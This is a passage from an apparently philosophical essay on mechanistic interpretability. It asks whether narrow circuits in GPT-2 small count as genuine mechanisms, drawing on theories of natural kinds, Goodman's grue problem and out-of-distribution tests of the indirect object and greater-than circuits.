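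Krickel's answer is to compare. A type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if at least one of these holds:

- The mechanism produces this phenomenon more often than it produces any other.
- This phenomenon comes from this mechanism more often than from any other.

Suppose 1,000 impulses reach a nerve ending and 200 of them release neurotransmitter, while stray causes, such as a researcher's electrode, produce another 10 releases. The mechanism succeeds only 20% of the time, but it accounts for 200 of the 210 releases, or 95%, so it meets the second condition and explains release. If its success rate fell to 5%, it would still explain release, because it would account for 50 of 60 releases.

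This improves on a fixed threshold, but the counts depend on how researchers sort tokens into types. Krickel concedes that the sorting depends partly on what researchers want to explain and what their methods let them investigate. Krickel's account covers explanations of types and leaves open whether a one-off causal chain is a mechanism, so someone could accept it and still agree with Glennan about Barthes.

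### Repetition and projection

The short argument against narrow circuits can now be stated in full:

1. A mechanism is regular by definition.
2. Whatever is regular carries over to new cases.
3. So a circuit that fails on new cases is not a mechanism.

Bogen and Glennan reject the claim that mechanisms are regular by definition. But the argument fails even if Andersen is right about that, because "new cases" can mean two things. A mechanism repeats when it works again on another case of the phenomenon that researchers identified it for. It projects when it, or what they have learned about it, also holds for something outside that phenomenon. The regularity Andersen defends is repetition. Neurotransmitter release has repeated countless times in nerve cells, but researchers had to study gland cells to learn whether they release hormones in the same way. Similarly, a circuit that works on many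 prompts from the same 15 templates is repeating, and we can't infer from its success there how it will do on other kinds of sentence.

The projection requirement therefore can't rest on the meaning of "mechanism", because if one-off mechanisms exist, the concept doesn't require even repetition, let alone anything more. Its proponents would do better to argue from usefulness, as Andersen and DesAutels do, since accepting ephemeral mechanisms doesn't make a circuit that holds for a handful of inputs any more useful.

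Glennan also requires some generality. The parts of an ephemeral mechanism need never come together again, but they must interact in a way that follows a pattern found elsewhere. A circuit could meet this standard and still fail as a whole on new sentences, as long as claims like "this head copies the name it attends to" held more widely. Bogen would not require even that, because he denies that causal explanations must include general statements.

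### Circuits traced on a single prompt

Researchers find most circuits by averaging over a dataset, so these circuits are claims about types of cases. Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, instead traces a circuit from one run of the network on one prompt, without using altered prompts or patching.

ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the score of the right answer. For each attention head involved, it splits the head's input into signals. A signal is the contribution of one earlier component along one of the directions to which the head's attention responds. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to a particular word. It then removes them one at a time, largest effect first, and recalculates the attention weight after each removal until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ repeats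 this for the heads that produced those signals and continues back through the network until nothing remains to trace. For indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits have 85 nodes and 154 edges on average.

Like the story of Barthes and the truck, such a circuit explains one outcome by the events that led to it. But researchers can rerun a prompt as often as they like, changing one thing at a time, which nobody can do with that afternoon in Paris. The heads and weights also stay in place between runs, and only the pattern of signals is specific to the prompt. So Andersen's complaint that one-off mechanisms don't allow repeated experiments barely applies here. However, a network with fixed weights does the same thing on the same prompt every time, so a thousand reruns give no more evidence about other prompts than one does.

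A one-prompt circuit can explain why a head attended to "Mary" and help explain why the network then preferred "Mary" to "John". That may be all that someone investigating a single strange output wants to know. But the circuit can't explain why GPT-2 small gets nearly all such prompts right, because that is a fact about many prompts. The circuit alone also doesn't show which features of the prompt mattered. A signal that directs attention away from "John" might depend on that particular name, on a name occurring twice, or on where the name first occurred. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparisons with other inputs.

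Franco and colleagues make such comparisons when they interpret the signals. For each signal, they find passages in a large collection of ordinary text where it is strong, and have a language model briefly describe what those passages have in common. They then test whether a model acting as judge accepts the description more often for such passages than for random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. An interpretable signal has something like the generality that Glennan requires of interactions, since its description holds for text unrelated to the prompt. Researchers know that the remaining signals affected the head's attention, but have no tested description of what they convey.

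Franco and colleagues also found that the single-prompt circuits form well-defined clusters, or prompt families. GPT-2 small has two, one for prompts that mention the indirect object first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") and one for prompts that mention the subject first. Heads in the two families receive systematically different signals, which the researchers interpret as different mechanisms for finding the right name. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already described subtle differences between the circuits for two prompts with opposite name orders. In Pythia-160m, the circuits vary with smaller changes in wording instead.

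Grouping circuits into a family turns token claims, each about a single prompt, into a claim about a type of prompt. If the circuits for many prompts with "Mary" first are similar, researchers can expect the circuit for a new prompt of that form to be similar too. This prediction counts as projection if they describe the phenomenon as the network's behaviour on one prompt, but as repetition if they describe it as the network's behaviour on prompts with that name order.

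Researchers who want to keep indirect object identification as a single phenomenon can treat the two families as what philosophers call multiple realisation, in which different mechanisms produce the same phenomenon. Krickel suggests that this happens when the phenomenon occurs in different contexts, each with its own mechanism, and name order could be such a context. But the number of mechanisms also depends on how the circuits are sorted. Franco and colleagues ran the task in four languages and found that the network reused components across languages, while the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Sorting the circuits by component may therefore give one mechanism, while sorting them by signal gives several. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism, so the two families may not be two mechanisms.

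## Projectibility and natural kinds

Whether circuits are sorted by component or by signal matters because only some ways of sorting things support predictions. A researcher who has traced similar circuits on a hundred prompts will expect a similar one on the next prompt. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the hundred prompts have in common. In the mid-twentieth century the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a perfect record on past cases isn't enough to justify such an expectation. Philosophers have since asked which categories are projectible, meaning that their observed cases give good reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. Many answer that these are the natural kinds, groupings that reflect real structure in the world. People who want circuits to hold beyond their tasks can draw on this work, because it seems to explain what an arbitrary collection of parts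 lacks.

### Green and grue

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue". Pick a future date, say the start of 2100. An object is grue if one of these is true:

- Someone examines it before 2100, and it is green.
- Nobody examines it before 2100, and it is blue.

An object can be grue without ever changing colour. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. The two hypotheses differ about an emerald that miners first dig up in 2101, which is green on the first and blue on the second.

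Examining more emeralds before 2100 doesn't help. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them makes the evidence more probable than the other does. Here both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before 2100 will be green:

odds after = odds before × P(observations | all green) / P(observations | all grue) = odds before × 1 / 1

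Observing a million green emeralds doesn't change the odds between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" (green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise), because both hypotheses predict those observations. Everyone should still expect later emeralds to be green, but the reason for preferring that hypothesis must come from something other than the number of green emeralds observed.

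The logical form of a definition can't show which word to use for predictions. "Grue" may seem artificial because its definition mentions a date, but "green" can be defined that way too. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen". *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) describes one of the first responses to this problem, in which Rudolf Carnap distinguished primitive properties such as green from complex ones such as grue. That distinction depends on what the words mean, so using it meant giving up the hope of a purely formal theory of evidence.

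Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched. People have used it in many past generalisations, and nobody has used "grue". Hatef points out that whether an induction is good then depends on the language someone uses to state it.

The same problem arises for circuits, even without invented words. Several descriptions of GPT-2 small's behaviour fit the indirect object templates equally well, so a researcher can't use a perfect score on those templates to decide which description to rely on for other sentences.

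### From projectible words to natural kinds

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) held that a word is projectible if it applies to all and only the members of some kind. Green emeralds form a kind because they resemble each other more than two grue emeralds would if only one of them were green. Quine thought evolution had given people a sense of similarity that suits the world reasonably well, but he doubted that similarity in general had much scientific standing.

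Khalidi (2023) explains in *Natural Kinds* that one problem with similarity is that any two things are similar in some respect. Atoms of the elements whose English names begin with "b" share that feature, but a chemist can infer nothing else about them from it. Khalidi thinks it is more promising to say that members of a real kind share a cluster of properties.

A very small sample can be enough to support a generalisation if the object studied belongs to a suitable kind. In the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's example, one piece of copper that conducts electricity is good evidence that all copper does. Hatef mentions Erwin Chargaff, who found regular proportions among the components of DNA in only nine types of organism and proposed them as a rule for all DNA. A researcher could likewise generalise from a circuit traced on one prompt if the other prompts are like it in whatever respect matters.

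But that researcher first has to know which prompts are alike in this way. Philosophers often leave such decisions to science, which seems circular because scientists use induction, which already relies on projectible categories. Hatef proposes avoiding this circularity by supporting the reality of scientific kinds with philosophical arguments for scientific realism, but concedes that this works only if those arguments don't depend on induction.

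### What holds a kind together

On the traditional view, every member of a kind shares an essence, as all water shares the structure H₂O. Animal species don't fit this view well, because biologists have found no genetic or bodily feature that could serve as the essence of, say, tigers. Richard Boyd therefore proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that usually occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. He called the mechanism homeostatic, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. For a species, the mechanism includes interbreeding, common descent and shared environmental pressures. This explains why we can learn a lot about other tigers by seeing one, and why a tiger can lack some of the usual features.

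In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus argues that the popular version of homeostatic property cluster theory differs from Boyd's own. Onishi and Serpico (2021) note in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* that Boyd accepted in 1999 that some clusters hold together without a homeostatic mechanism. The popular version is the relevant one for circuits because it bases kinds on mechanisms.

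Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that causal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural kind. An up quark has a fixed spin, charge and mass, and as far as anyone knows no mechanism keeps these together. It may be a basic law that they occur together. Slater still treats a kind as a cluster of properties, but requires only that the cluster be stable in a certain way. He compares it to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at a shopping centre, the other two are probably there too. Similarly, a few properties from a stable cluster are a reliable sign that most of the others are present.

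Khalidi kept the appeal to causes but loosened the idea of a mechanism. In a 2018 account that Onishi and Serpico examine, he described natural kinds as highly connected nodes in a network of causes. Gold's atomic number, together with one of a few possible mass numbers, leads to its atomic radius, its ionisation energies and many other properties. We can therefore infer a lot about something from knowing that it is gold.

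Sören Häggqvist went further in 2005 by identifying naturalness with projectibility alone. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero (2023) defends a version of this view on which a category is natural to the degree that it is projectible. Valero favors this view because each earlier theory excluded categories that scientists have good reason to use. "Tiger" supports a great many predictions, while "discovered on a Tuesday" supports almost none. Jade falls somewhere between. Philosophers usually deny that it is a natural kind because the word covers two different minerals, but both are hard and make good stone tools.

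Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, proposes that a category is a natural kind for a domain of enquiry if the science of that domain can't succeed without it. A biologist has to divide a pig into cells, and a biochemist has to divide it into molecules. The two divisions are equally natural, and both correspond to something real in the pig.

None of these theories was about neural networks, but one can work out what each would require of a circuit. In the table, the members of the kind are the network runs in which the circuit produces the answer.

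| Account | What makes a category a natural kind | What that would require of a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd | A causal mechanism keeps its properties together | Something, presumably the trained weights, makes the circuit's activities occur together from run to run |
| Slater | Some of its properties reliably indicate the rest | Seeing some of the heads play their roles is a good sign that the others are playing theirs |
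| Khalidi | It is a highly connected node in a causal network | Many other facts about the run depend on the circuit |
| Valero | Nothing beyond its degree of projectibility | The more one can predict about new runs, the more natural the unit |
| Magnus | Successful science of some domain needs it | Researchers can't explain and predict the behaviour in some domain without it |

### The argument for the projection requirement

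Someone who distrusts narrow circuits can now argue as follows:

1. To call a circuit a unit of computation is to claim more than that its parts are on a list. It is to claim that the circuit forms a natural kind.
2. Natural kinds support inductions to new cases.
3. A circuit tied to one task distribution supports no inductions beyond it.
4. So such a circuit is not a genuine unit of computation.

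This argument is a reconstruction. Its second premise comes from the philosophers just discussed, who were mostly writing about minerals, living things and physical particles. Critics of narrow circuits appear to assume the first and third premises.

The first half of premise 1 is hard to deny. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 attention heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small, and nobody thinks every such set forms a unit. A researcher who calls one of these sets a circuit claims that its heads are related in some way.

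Parts can form a unit without forming a kind. The Moon is a unit because gravity holds its rocks together, and it would still be one if no other moon existed. On Glennan's account, the accident that killed Roland Barthes was a mechanism even though it happened only once. A circuit could also be a particular, one structure in one set of trained weights. Some biologists and philosophers think that even species are particulars, so that a tiger is a part of its species rather than a member of a kind. Slater doubts this view.

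This reply helps the defender of a narrow circuit less than it might seem to, because particulars support predictions too. Astronomers can predict where the Moon will be next year, and biologists who regard species as particulars still expect the next tiger to resemble the last one. Even if a circuit is a particular, it runs on many inputs, so one can always ask on which of them it will behave the same way.

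Researchers also use kind terms for the parts they find. "Head 9 of layer 9" refers to a particular component of GPT-2 small, whereas "name mover" refers to a type of component that could occur in other networks. Premise 1 is more plausible for claims that use kind terms. If "name mover" applied to one head on 15 templates and implied nothing further about that head or any other, it would only be another name for that head.

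### How new the new cases have to be

Premise 2 also has critics. Magnus and another philosopher argue that some legitimate scientific categories are only weakly projectible, and Valero replies to them. But even if all kinds support induction, "new cases" is ambiguous, as it was in the argument about regularity. It could mean unseen inputs from the same task distribution or inputs from outside it.

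A circuit that works only on its own task can still support many inductions from tested prompts to untested ones within that task. Suppose a researcher fills 15 templates using a list of 100 names. Choosing a subject and an indirect object allows 100 × 99 = 9,900 combinations, or 148,500 prompts across the templates, even without varying the places or objects. If the circuit does well on a random thousand of these, that is good evidence about the rest. The indirect object circuit again performed well when Nainani and colleagues retested it on prompts of the original kind.

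Premise 2 is plausible if it is about unseen inputs from the same distribution, but a narrow circuit can handle those inputs too, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion does follow if the premise is about inputs from outside the distribution, but the premise is then stricter than several of the leading accounts of natural kinds. Magnus counts a category as natural relative to a domain, so a circuit could be a natural kind for sentences like those in the templates. Slater also treats stability as relative, both to the interests of an enquiry and to physical conditions. A cluster of properties that holds together only in a laboratory dish can be a kind for a biologist who works with such dishes.

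One objection to making natural kinds relative to domains is that, if a domain can be as small as anyone likes, every circuit is a natural kind for the inputs on which it succeeds. Magnus devotes a chapter, "The menace of triviality", to this sort of worry. His definition partly answers it by requiring a natural kind to be indispensable to successful science of its domain. Fifteen sentence templates are hardly a domain with a science of its own, but "how GPT-2 small keeps track of who is who in a sentence" might be. So relativity to a domain answers objections about a circuit's performance on arithmetic, but it is a much weaker answer to objections about its performance on ordinary sentences with indirect objects.

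Premise 3 is also stronger than the evidence usually allows. Testing a circuit on only one distribution doesn't show that it works only there. Even when the whole circuit fails on new inputs, researchers may still be able to predict what some of its parts will do.

### Degrees of projectibility

Projectibility also comes in degrees, which fits badly with the conclusion that a circuit either is or isn't a genuine unit. Suppose that a circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 on its templates, 0.7 when another sentence comes first, 0.4 on questions and 0.1 on French translations. A requirement to "hold beyond the task" needs a minimum score and a list of the inputs that count. The idea of a natural kind gives no basis for choosing between a minimum of 0.5 and one of 0.8. Andersen ran into much the same difficulty when trying to say how often a mechanism has to succeed.

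Most categories, even odd ones such as "things heavier than my head", support at least a few predictions. Valero thinks a difference of degree is enough to explain the contrast between arbitrary categories and natural ones, and doesn't try to draw a line between them. Applied to circuits, this gives a weaker conclusion than the one in the argument. Other things being equal, a circuit that supports predictions over a narrower range is a less natural unit, but still a real one.

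"Other things being equal" is important because range alone is a poor guide. The complete network always matches itself, so it is a perfectly faithful "circuit" on every input. It explains nothing, because it leaves nothing out. Similarly, the category of things heavier than a person's head covers a huge number of objects and reveals very little about any of them. Categories like "tiger" and "gold" are valuable because a small amount of information leads to many correct predictions. Judging a circuit therefore means weighing its range against how much of the network it includes and how specific its predictions are.

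### Craver's objection

The projection requirement has a further problem if kinds themselves depend on mechanisms. Carl Craver, whose test for the parts of a mechanism came up earlier, raised the problem in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) as an objection to Boyd's theory. Boyd's supporters hoped that it would provide an objective way to settle disputes about classification, with one rule for splitting categories and another for lumping them together:

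- If two different mechanisms produce what people took to be one kind, split it in two.
- If a single mechanism produces what people took to be two kinds, lump them into one.

Onishi and Serpico illustrate the rules with mental disorders. If psychiatrists found that two kinds of mechanism underlie schizophrenia, they should recognise two disorders. If they found that major and minor depression have the same kind of mechanism, they should treat them as one. Craver had already explored the limits of the splitting rule in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (2004), using the separation of memory for facts from memory for skills as one example.

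The rules work only if there is an objective way to count mechanisms, and Craver argued that human interests affect the count in three places.

First, someone has to choose which mechanism defines the kind. People catch HIV in different ways, including through sex and from shared needles, but the virus then does much the same thing in the body. Someone trying to prevent infections may want to classify cases by how people caught the virus, while a doctor treating patients may want to classify them by what the virus is doing now. In late-stage syphilis, by contrast, one infection can lead to quite different disorders.

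Interests also affect whether two mechanisms are of the same type. No two nerve endings release neurotransmitter in exactly the same way when the process is described in enough detail, but under a looser description nerve cells and gland cells may share one mechanism. Counting only the differences that have effects doesn't help, because any difference scientists can detect has some effect. Whether a difference is too small to matter also depends on what one wants to know.

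Third, the boundary of a mechanism depends on the phenomenon someone has chosen to explain, as Glennan's law implies.

This leads to an argument against using kinds to test circuits:

1. Natural kinds are grounded in mechanisms.
2. Choosing a mechanism, setting its boundary and deciding whether two mechanisms are the same all depend partly on interests.
3. So what counts as a natural kind depends partly on interests.
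4. So natural kinds can't supply an interest-free test of whether a mechanism is genuine.

Craver attributes the first step to Boyd's theory and argues for the second and third. The fourth step is a reconstruction that extends his point, because he was asking whether Boyd's theory could settle disputes about kinds in sciences such as psychology.

This problem arises in interpretability with GPT-2 small's two families of circuits. How many mechanisms "the indirect object circuit" covers depends on whether one compares signals or attention heads. A critic who says it isn't a natural kind because it lumps together two mechanisms, one for each name order, therefore has to choose a level of detail before the splitting rule gives an answer.

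### Two attempts to escape

A supporter of the projection requirement could reject step 1 and base kinds on something other than mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico consider two such accounts, Khalidi's and Slater's. They conclude that Khalidi's still gives interests a role and that Slater's gives up too much by avoiding mechanisms.

Their objection to Khalidi is that the number of nodes in a causal network depends on how someone draws it. Suppose that property A produces an effect when it occurs with either B or C. One could draw this in at least three ways:

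- as one node, "A with B or C"
- as two nodes, "A with B" and "A with C"
- as a node for A alone, with B and C as background conditions

All three drawings can represent the same causal facts. But if kinds are highly connected nodes, the first drawing suggests one kind and the second suggests two. Onishi and Serpico ask whether gold at two slightly different temperatures is one kind or two. Khalidi could say that only a thing's primary properties belong in the node. But the properties of thorium-234 can result from the decay of uranium-238, so they might count as derived, and then thorium-234 would not be a kind.

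The same problem arises in transformers. A researcher can draw an attention head as one node or give its query and key separate nodes, and this choice changes the number of nodes and edges in the circuit.

Slater's account avoids this because it doesn't require any causal story, but Onishi and Serpico argue that it then can't justify some good inductions. In 2013 Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton described tiny gears on a young planthopper's hind legs that synchronise the legs when it jumps. After finding such gears in one planthopper, a biologist would expect them in others of the same species. Something so intricate must have a cause in the insect's genes, development or evolution, and the others probably share that cause. A stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect gears in the others, because gears weren't among those properties.

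One reply is that biologists have a good record with this sort of prediction. When they find a complicated limb structure in one member of a species, others usually have it too, and that record is itself a reason to trust the prediction. Onishi and Serpico answer that this leaves open whether the gears belong to the known cluster or indicate a separate kind. Their answer seems too demanding, since every induction leaves its conclusion open to some extent. However, biologists have had centuries to build their record with species, while researchers have had only a few years to build one with circuits.

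The planthopper also suggests that the projection requirement puts things in the wrong order. Knowing that the gears have a shared cause justifies expecting them in other insects. Similarly, finding that certain heads write out whichever name they attend to gives a researcher reason to expect them to copy names that nobody has tested. A good score on 15 templates gives little reason to expect a circuit to handle a new kind of sentence. On this view, understanding a mechanism helps people judge how far it will project, but under the requirement they must establish that a circuit projects before they may call it a mechanism.

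Onishi and Serpico conclude that any satisfactory account of natural kinds must include interests, but they don't infer that kinds are unreal. People choose a purpose, and the world then determines which categories serve it. They call this view pluralism and distinguish it from relativism. Khalidi also warns against concluding too quickly that a category that depends on interests is merely conventional. Craver himself co-wrote *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), which treats disorders as clusters held together by mechanisms and calls them "objectively grounded features of the causal structure of the mind/brain".

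Researchers can therefore accept Craver's objection and still test whether a circuit projects. Once they have specified which inputs they care about and how closely the circuit has to match the network, the result no longer depends on what they want. But the concept of a natural kind doesn't determine which inputs they should choose. A critic who rejects a circuit because it fails on sentences outside the templates has to explain why those sentences matter, just as its defender has to explain why the templates do.

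## What can fail when a circuit leaves its task

A critic who rejects a circuit because of its results on new sentences also has to say what went wrong on them. "The circuit fails off-distribution" can mean any of these:

- The circuit, running alone, stops solving the task.
- The circuit stops matching the whole network.
- The circuit's parts change their roles.
- The algorithm that researchers ascribed to the circuit no longer describes what happens.

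One of these can happen without the others, and they don't count equally against the circuit.

### Solving the task and matching the network

Researchers use a circuit to explain a network, so the circuit should do well where the network does well and badly where the network does badly. Some invented logit differences show how solving the task can come apart from matching the network:

| Case | Network | Circuit | Faithfulness | Does the circuit solve the task? | Does it match the network? |
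|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the circuit fails | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | Barely | No |
| The circuit outscores the network | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.67 | Yes | No |
| Both prefer the wrong name | −2.0 | −1.9 | 0.95 | No | Yes |

When both prefer the wrong name, the circuit is still faithful, and it may explain why the network makes that mistake.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17". The network assigns higher probability to two-digit numbers above 32. They found a circuit in which attention heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence and late MLP blocks raise the logits of later years. They then tried "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be a smaller number. The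 network still predicted larger ones because it was using the same circuit, so its wrong answers are evidence that the circuit operates beyond the sentences on which it was found.

A network can also fail because it doesn't use a circuit that would have helped. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 small repeated the 32, using a different set of heads and MLP blocks.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 language models on the same sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums in digits, then measured how much the model relied on those units for each sum in words. Models almost always got a sum wrong when they barely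 used these units, and were right more often, though far from always, when they used them more. So a model's failure on "forty-four plus twenty-two" may not be evidence against an account of how it adds 44 and 22. However, de Varda and colleagues identified only which units the models use, not what procedure the units carry out.

The faithfulness ratio is also harder to interpret when the network does badly, because the network's score is the denominator. If the circuit scores 0.3 and the network 0.1, faithfulness is 3, although both scores are close to chance.

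### Roles and algorithms

Whether a part has changed its role depends on how one describes the role. Induction heads are named for what they do on repeated sequences such as A B … A. At the second A, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the induction heads in the indirect object circuit do this on repeated sequences of random tokens. In the circuit, though, the heads' output signals where the first "John" stood. Their role is therefore the same in both settings if it is described as attending to whatever followed the earlier occurrence, but not if it is described as predicting the next token, which they do only on the random sequences.

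The algorithm can change even if a part keeps its role. Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover, and it copies the right name whichever of the two names comes first. Franco and colleagues found that it receives very different signals depending on the order. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four other heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. When the right name comes first, this mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive. If they are right, the head copies the right name in both orders, but the network finds that name by its place in the pair only when it comes second.

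### Four directions

How much a failure matters also depends on how far researchers have moved from the original prompts, and in which direction.

| Direction | Example for the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|
| New inputs of the same form | The 15 templates, filled with untested names or objects |
| New forms of the task | An extra sentence about Mary, or a French translation |
| Other tasks | Completing a date |
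| Other networks | Pythia-160m completing the same sentences |

A claim about a set of templates covers new inputs of the same form, while the name "circuit for identifying indirect objects" also covers new forms of the task. This wider claim could well be false. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. Failure on other tasks is much less damaging, since few people expect a circuit for names to complete dates.

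Applying a circuit to another network is a special case because researchers cannot run GPT-2 small's 26 heads inside Pythia-160m. They can carry over only a description, such as "some heads copy names, and others reduce those heads' attention to the repeated name". They then have to find a circuit in the second network and compare its roles and algorithm with those in the first.

The line between a new form of a task and another task is often unclear. Hanna and colleagues ran their circuit for dates on three other kinds of prompt, ablating everything outside it:

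- When the sentence gave the years in which something "started" and "ended", the circuit recovered 98.8% of the network's performance.
- When the sentence gave a range of prices, it recovered 88.9%.
- On lists of rising numbers, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", it recovered 67.8%.

The network used the whole date circuit for the lists, plus another MLP block and two more heads. Including these raised the figure to 90.3%. So the low score meant that the circuit was incomplete for the lists, not that the network had stopped using it.

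### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani and colleagues made the most detailed study of a circuit on new forms of its task. They designed two sets of prompts that the indirect object circuit's three-step algorithm can't solve. One set adds "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice. The other also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. The algorithm removes repeated names, so in both sets it has no name left to output. On another reading, the algorithm removes the name that occurs most often, so it should answer "John" when "Mary" occurs three times.

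They ran the network and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit solves the task on all three sets, but it no longer matches the network. When "Mary" occurs three times, the network makes the right name about 3.4 times as probable as the wrong one, while the circuit makes it about 24 times as probable. Faithfulness jumps because the network's score falls while the circuit's stays almost the same as on the original prompts.

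Most heads in the circuit kept their roles. Their attention to the relevant words typically changed by no more than 0.05, although one S-inhibition head changed substantially on both new sets. But the algorithm no longer describes what happens, because both the network and the circuit favour "Mary" where the algorithm gives no answer or the wrong one.

### How ablation supplied the answer

The circuit outscores the network because researchers who run it alone ablate each head outside the positions where the circuit includes it. Wang and colleagues included each head only at certain positions in the sentence. They included the duplicate token heads, which detect repeated names, only at the second "John". No other name repeats in the original prompts, so ablating these heads elsewhere does little harm.

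On the new prompts, the same procedure also ablates the duplicate token heads at the second "Mary". The rest of the circuit then receives a signal that "John" is repeated, but not that "Mary" is. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", which leaves "Mary". By choosing which positions to leave intact, the researchers in effect marked "John" as the wrong answer.

The whole network gets both signals. In the whole network, one S-inhibition head, head 6 of layer 8, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favour "John" even in the whole network, which may help explain why the network still usually gets the answer right. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second occurrence of the subject. The effect is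 a by-product of the test and plays no part in how GPT-2 small solves the task.

They then searched for a new circuit on each set of prompts. Anani and colleagues, who did the same with image classifiers, regard this as a stronger test than running the old circuit on new inputs. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original edges. The circuit for prompts with "Mary" twice added 10 edges from the second "Mary", and the circuit for prompts with "Mary" three times added 20. The overlap in edges is the number shared divided by the number found in either circuit:

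110 / 120 = 92% and 110 / 130 = 85%

The new circuits keep every original edge, so the overlap falls below 100% only because they add more. The extra edges lower the circuit's score, as expected, because they cause the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well.

This brings the circuit much closer to the network on prompts that contain "Mary" three times, but only slightly closer on prompts that contain it twice. On the first set, the old circuit scored 1.947 too high, while the new one scores 0.253 too low and has a faithfulness of 0.79. On the second, the old circuit scored 0.604 too high, while the new one scores 0.497 too low and has a faithfulness of 0.77. The network and the new circuit both do better on the second set when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this to a head in layer 2 that attends mainly to whichever name appeared first.

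### What each side can make of the result

A defender of the task-relative view can say that the original circuit was right about the original prompts. Those prompts contain no second "Mary", so edges from that position couldn't be relevant to them. The mismatch appeared when researchers applied the circuit's list of positions to sentences with more positions. The network uses all of the circuit's heads on the new prompts too, so they were not an arbitrary collection.

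Supporters of the projection requirement can reply that researchers could not have foreseen any of this from the circuit's faithfulness of 0.895 on the templates. A researcher who relied on the circuit would have greatly overestimated the network's confidence, and one who relied on the algorithm would have expected the network to fail. Supporters can also cite the reuse of the heads, which suggests that real units do carry over.

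Both replies are reasonable because they concern different claims. The claim about which heads matter carried over, but the claims about the exact edges and the algorithm did not.

The result is also a practical case of Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue". Consider two descriptions of the duplicate token heads' place in the circuit:

- They contribute at the second "John".
- They contribute wherever a name repeats.

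These descriptions give the same predictions for every original prompt but different ones once "Mary" repeats, where the description that covers any repeated name is better. There was already some reason to prefer it, because Wang and colleagues had tested duplicate token heads on random tokens and found that they attend to an earlier occurrence of whatever token repeats. That test of individual heads was a better guide to the new sentences than the whole circuit's score on the original prompts.

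Wang and colleagues had also used their account of the circuit to write prompts that repeat the right name to mislead the network, and the network did worse on them. So their account correctly predicted the direction of the change outside the templates, even though the three-step summary was wrong about the answer.

### Simplified models that match only familiar inputs

Researchers had found similar errors before anyone tested the indirect object circuit this way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. The network predicted closing brackets mainly through an attention head that finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They simplified this head in several ways and compared the simplified network with the original.

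One simplification reduced the attention head's queries and keys to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect, so the simplification understated how well the network generalises. Another simplification made the head put all its attention on one bracket. This version approximated the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original and so overstated how well the network generalises.

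A similar gap appeared when networks trained to complete Java code were tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one apparent induction head cut agreement with the original network on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

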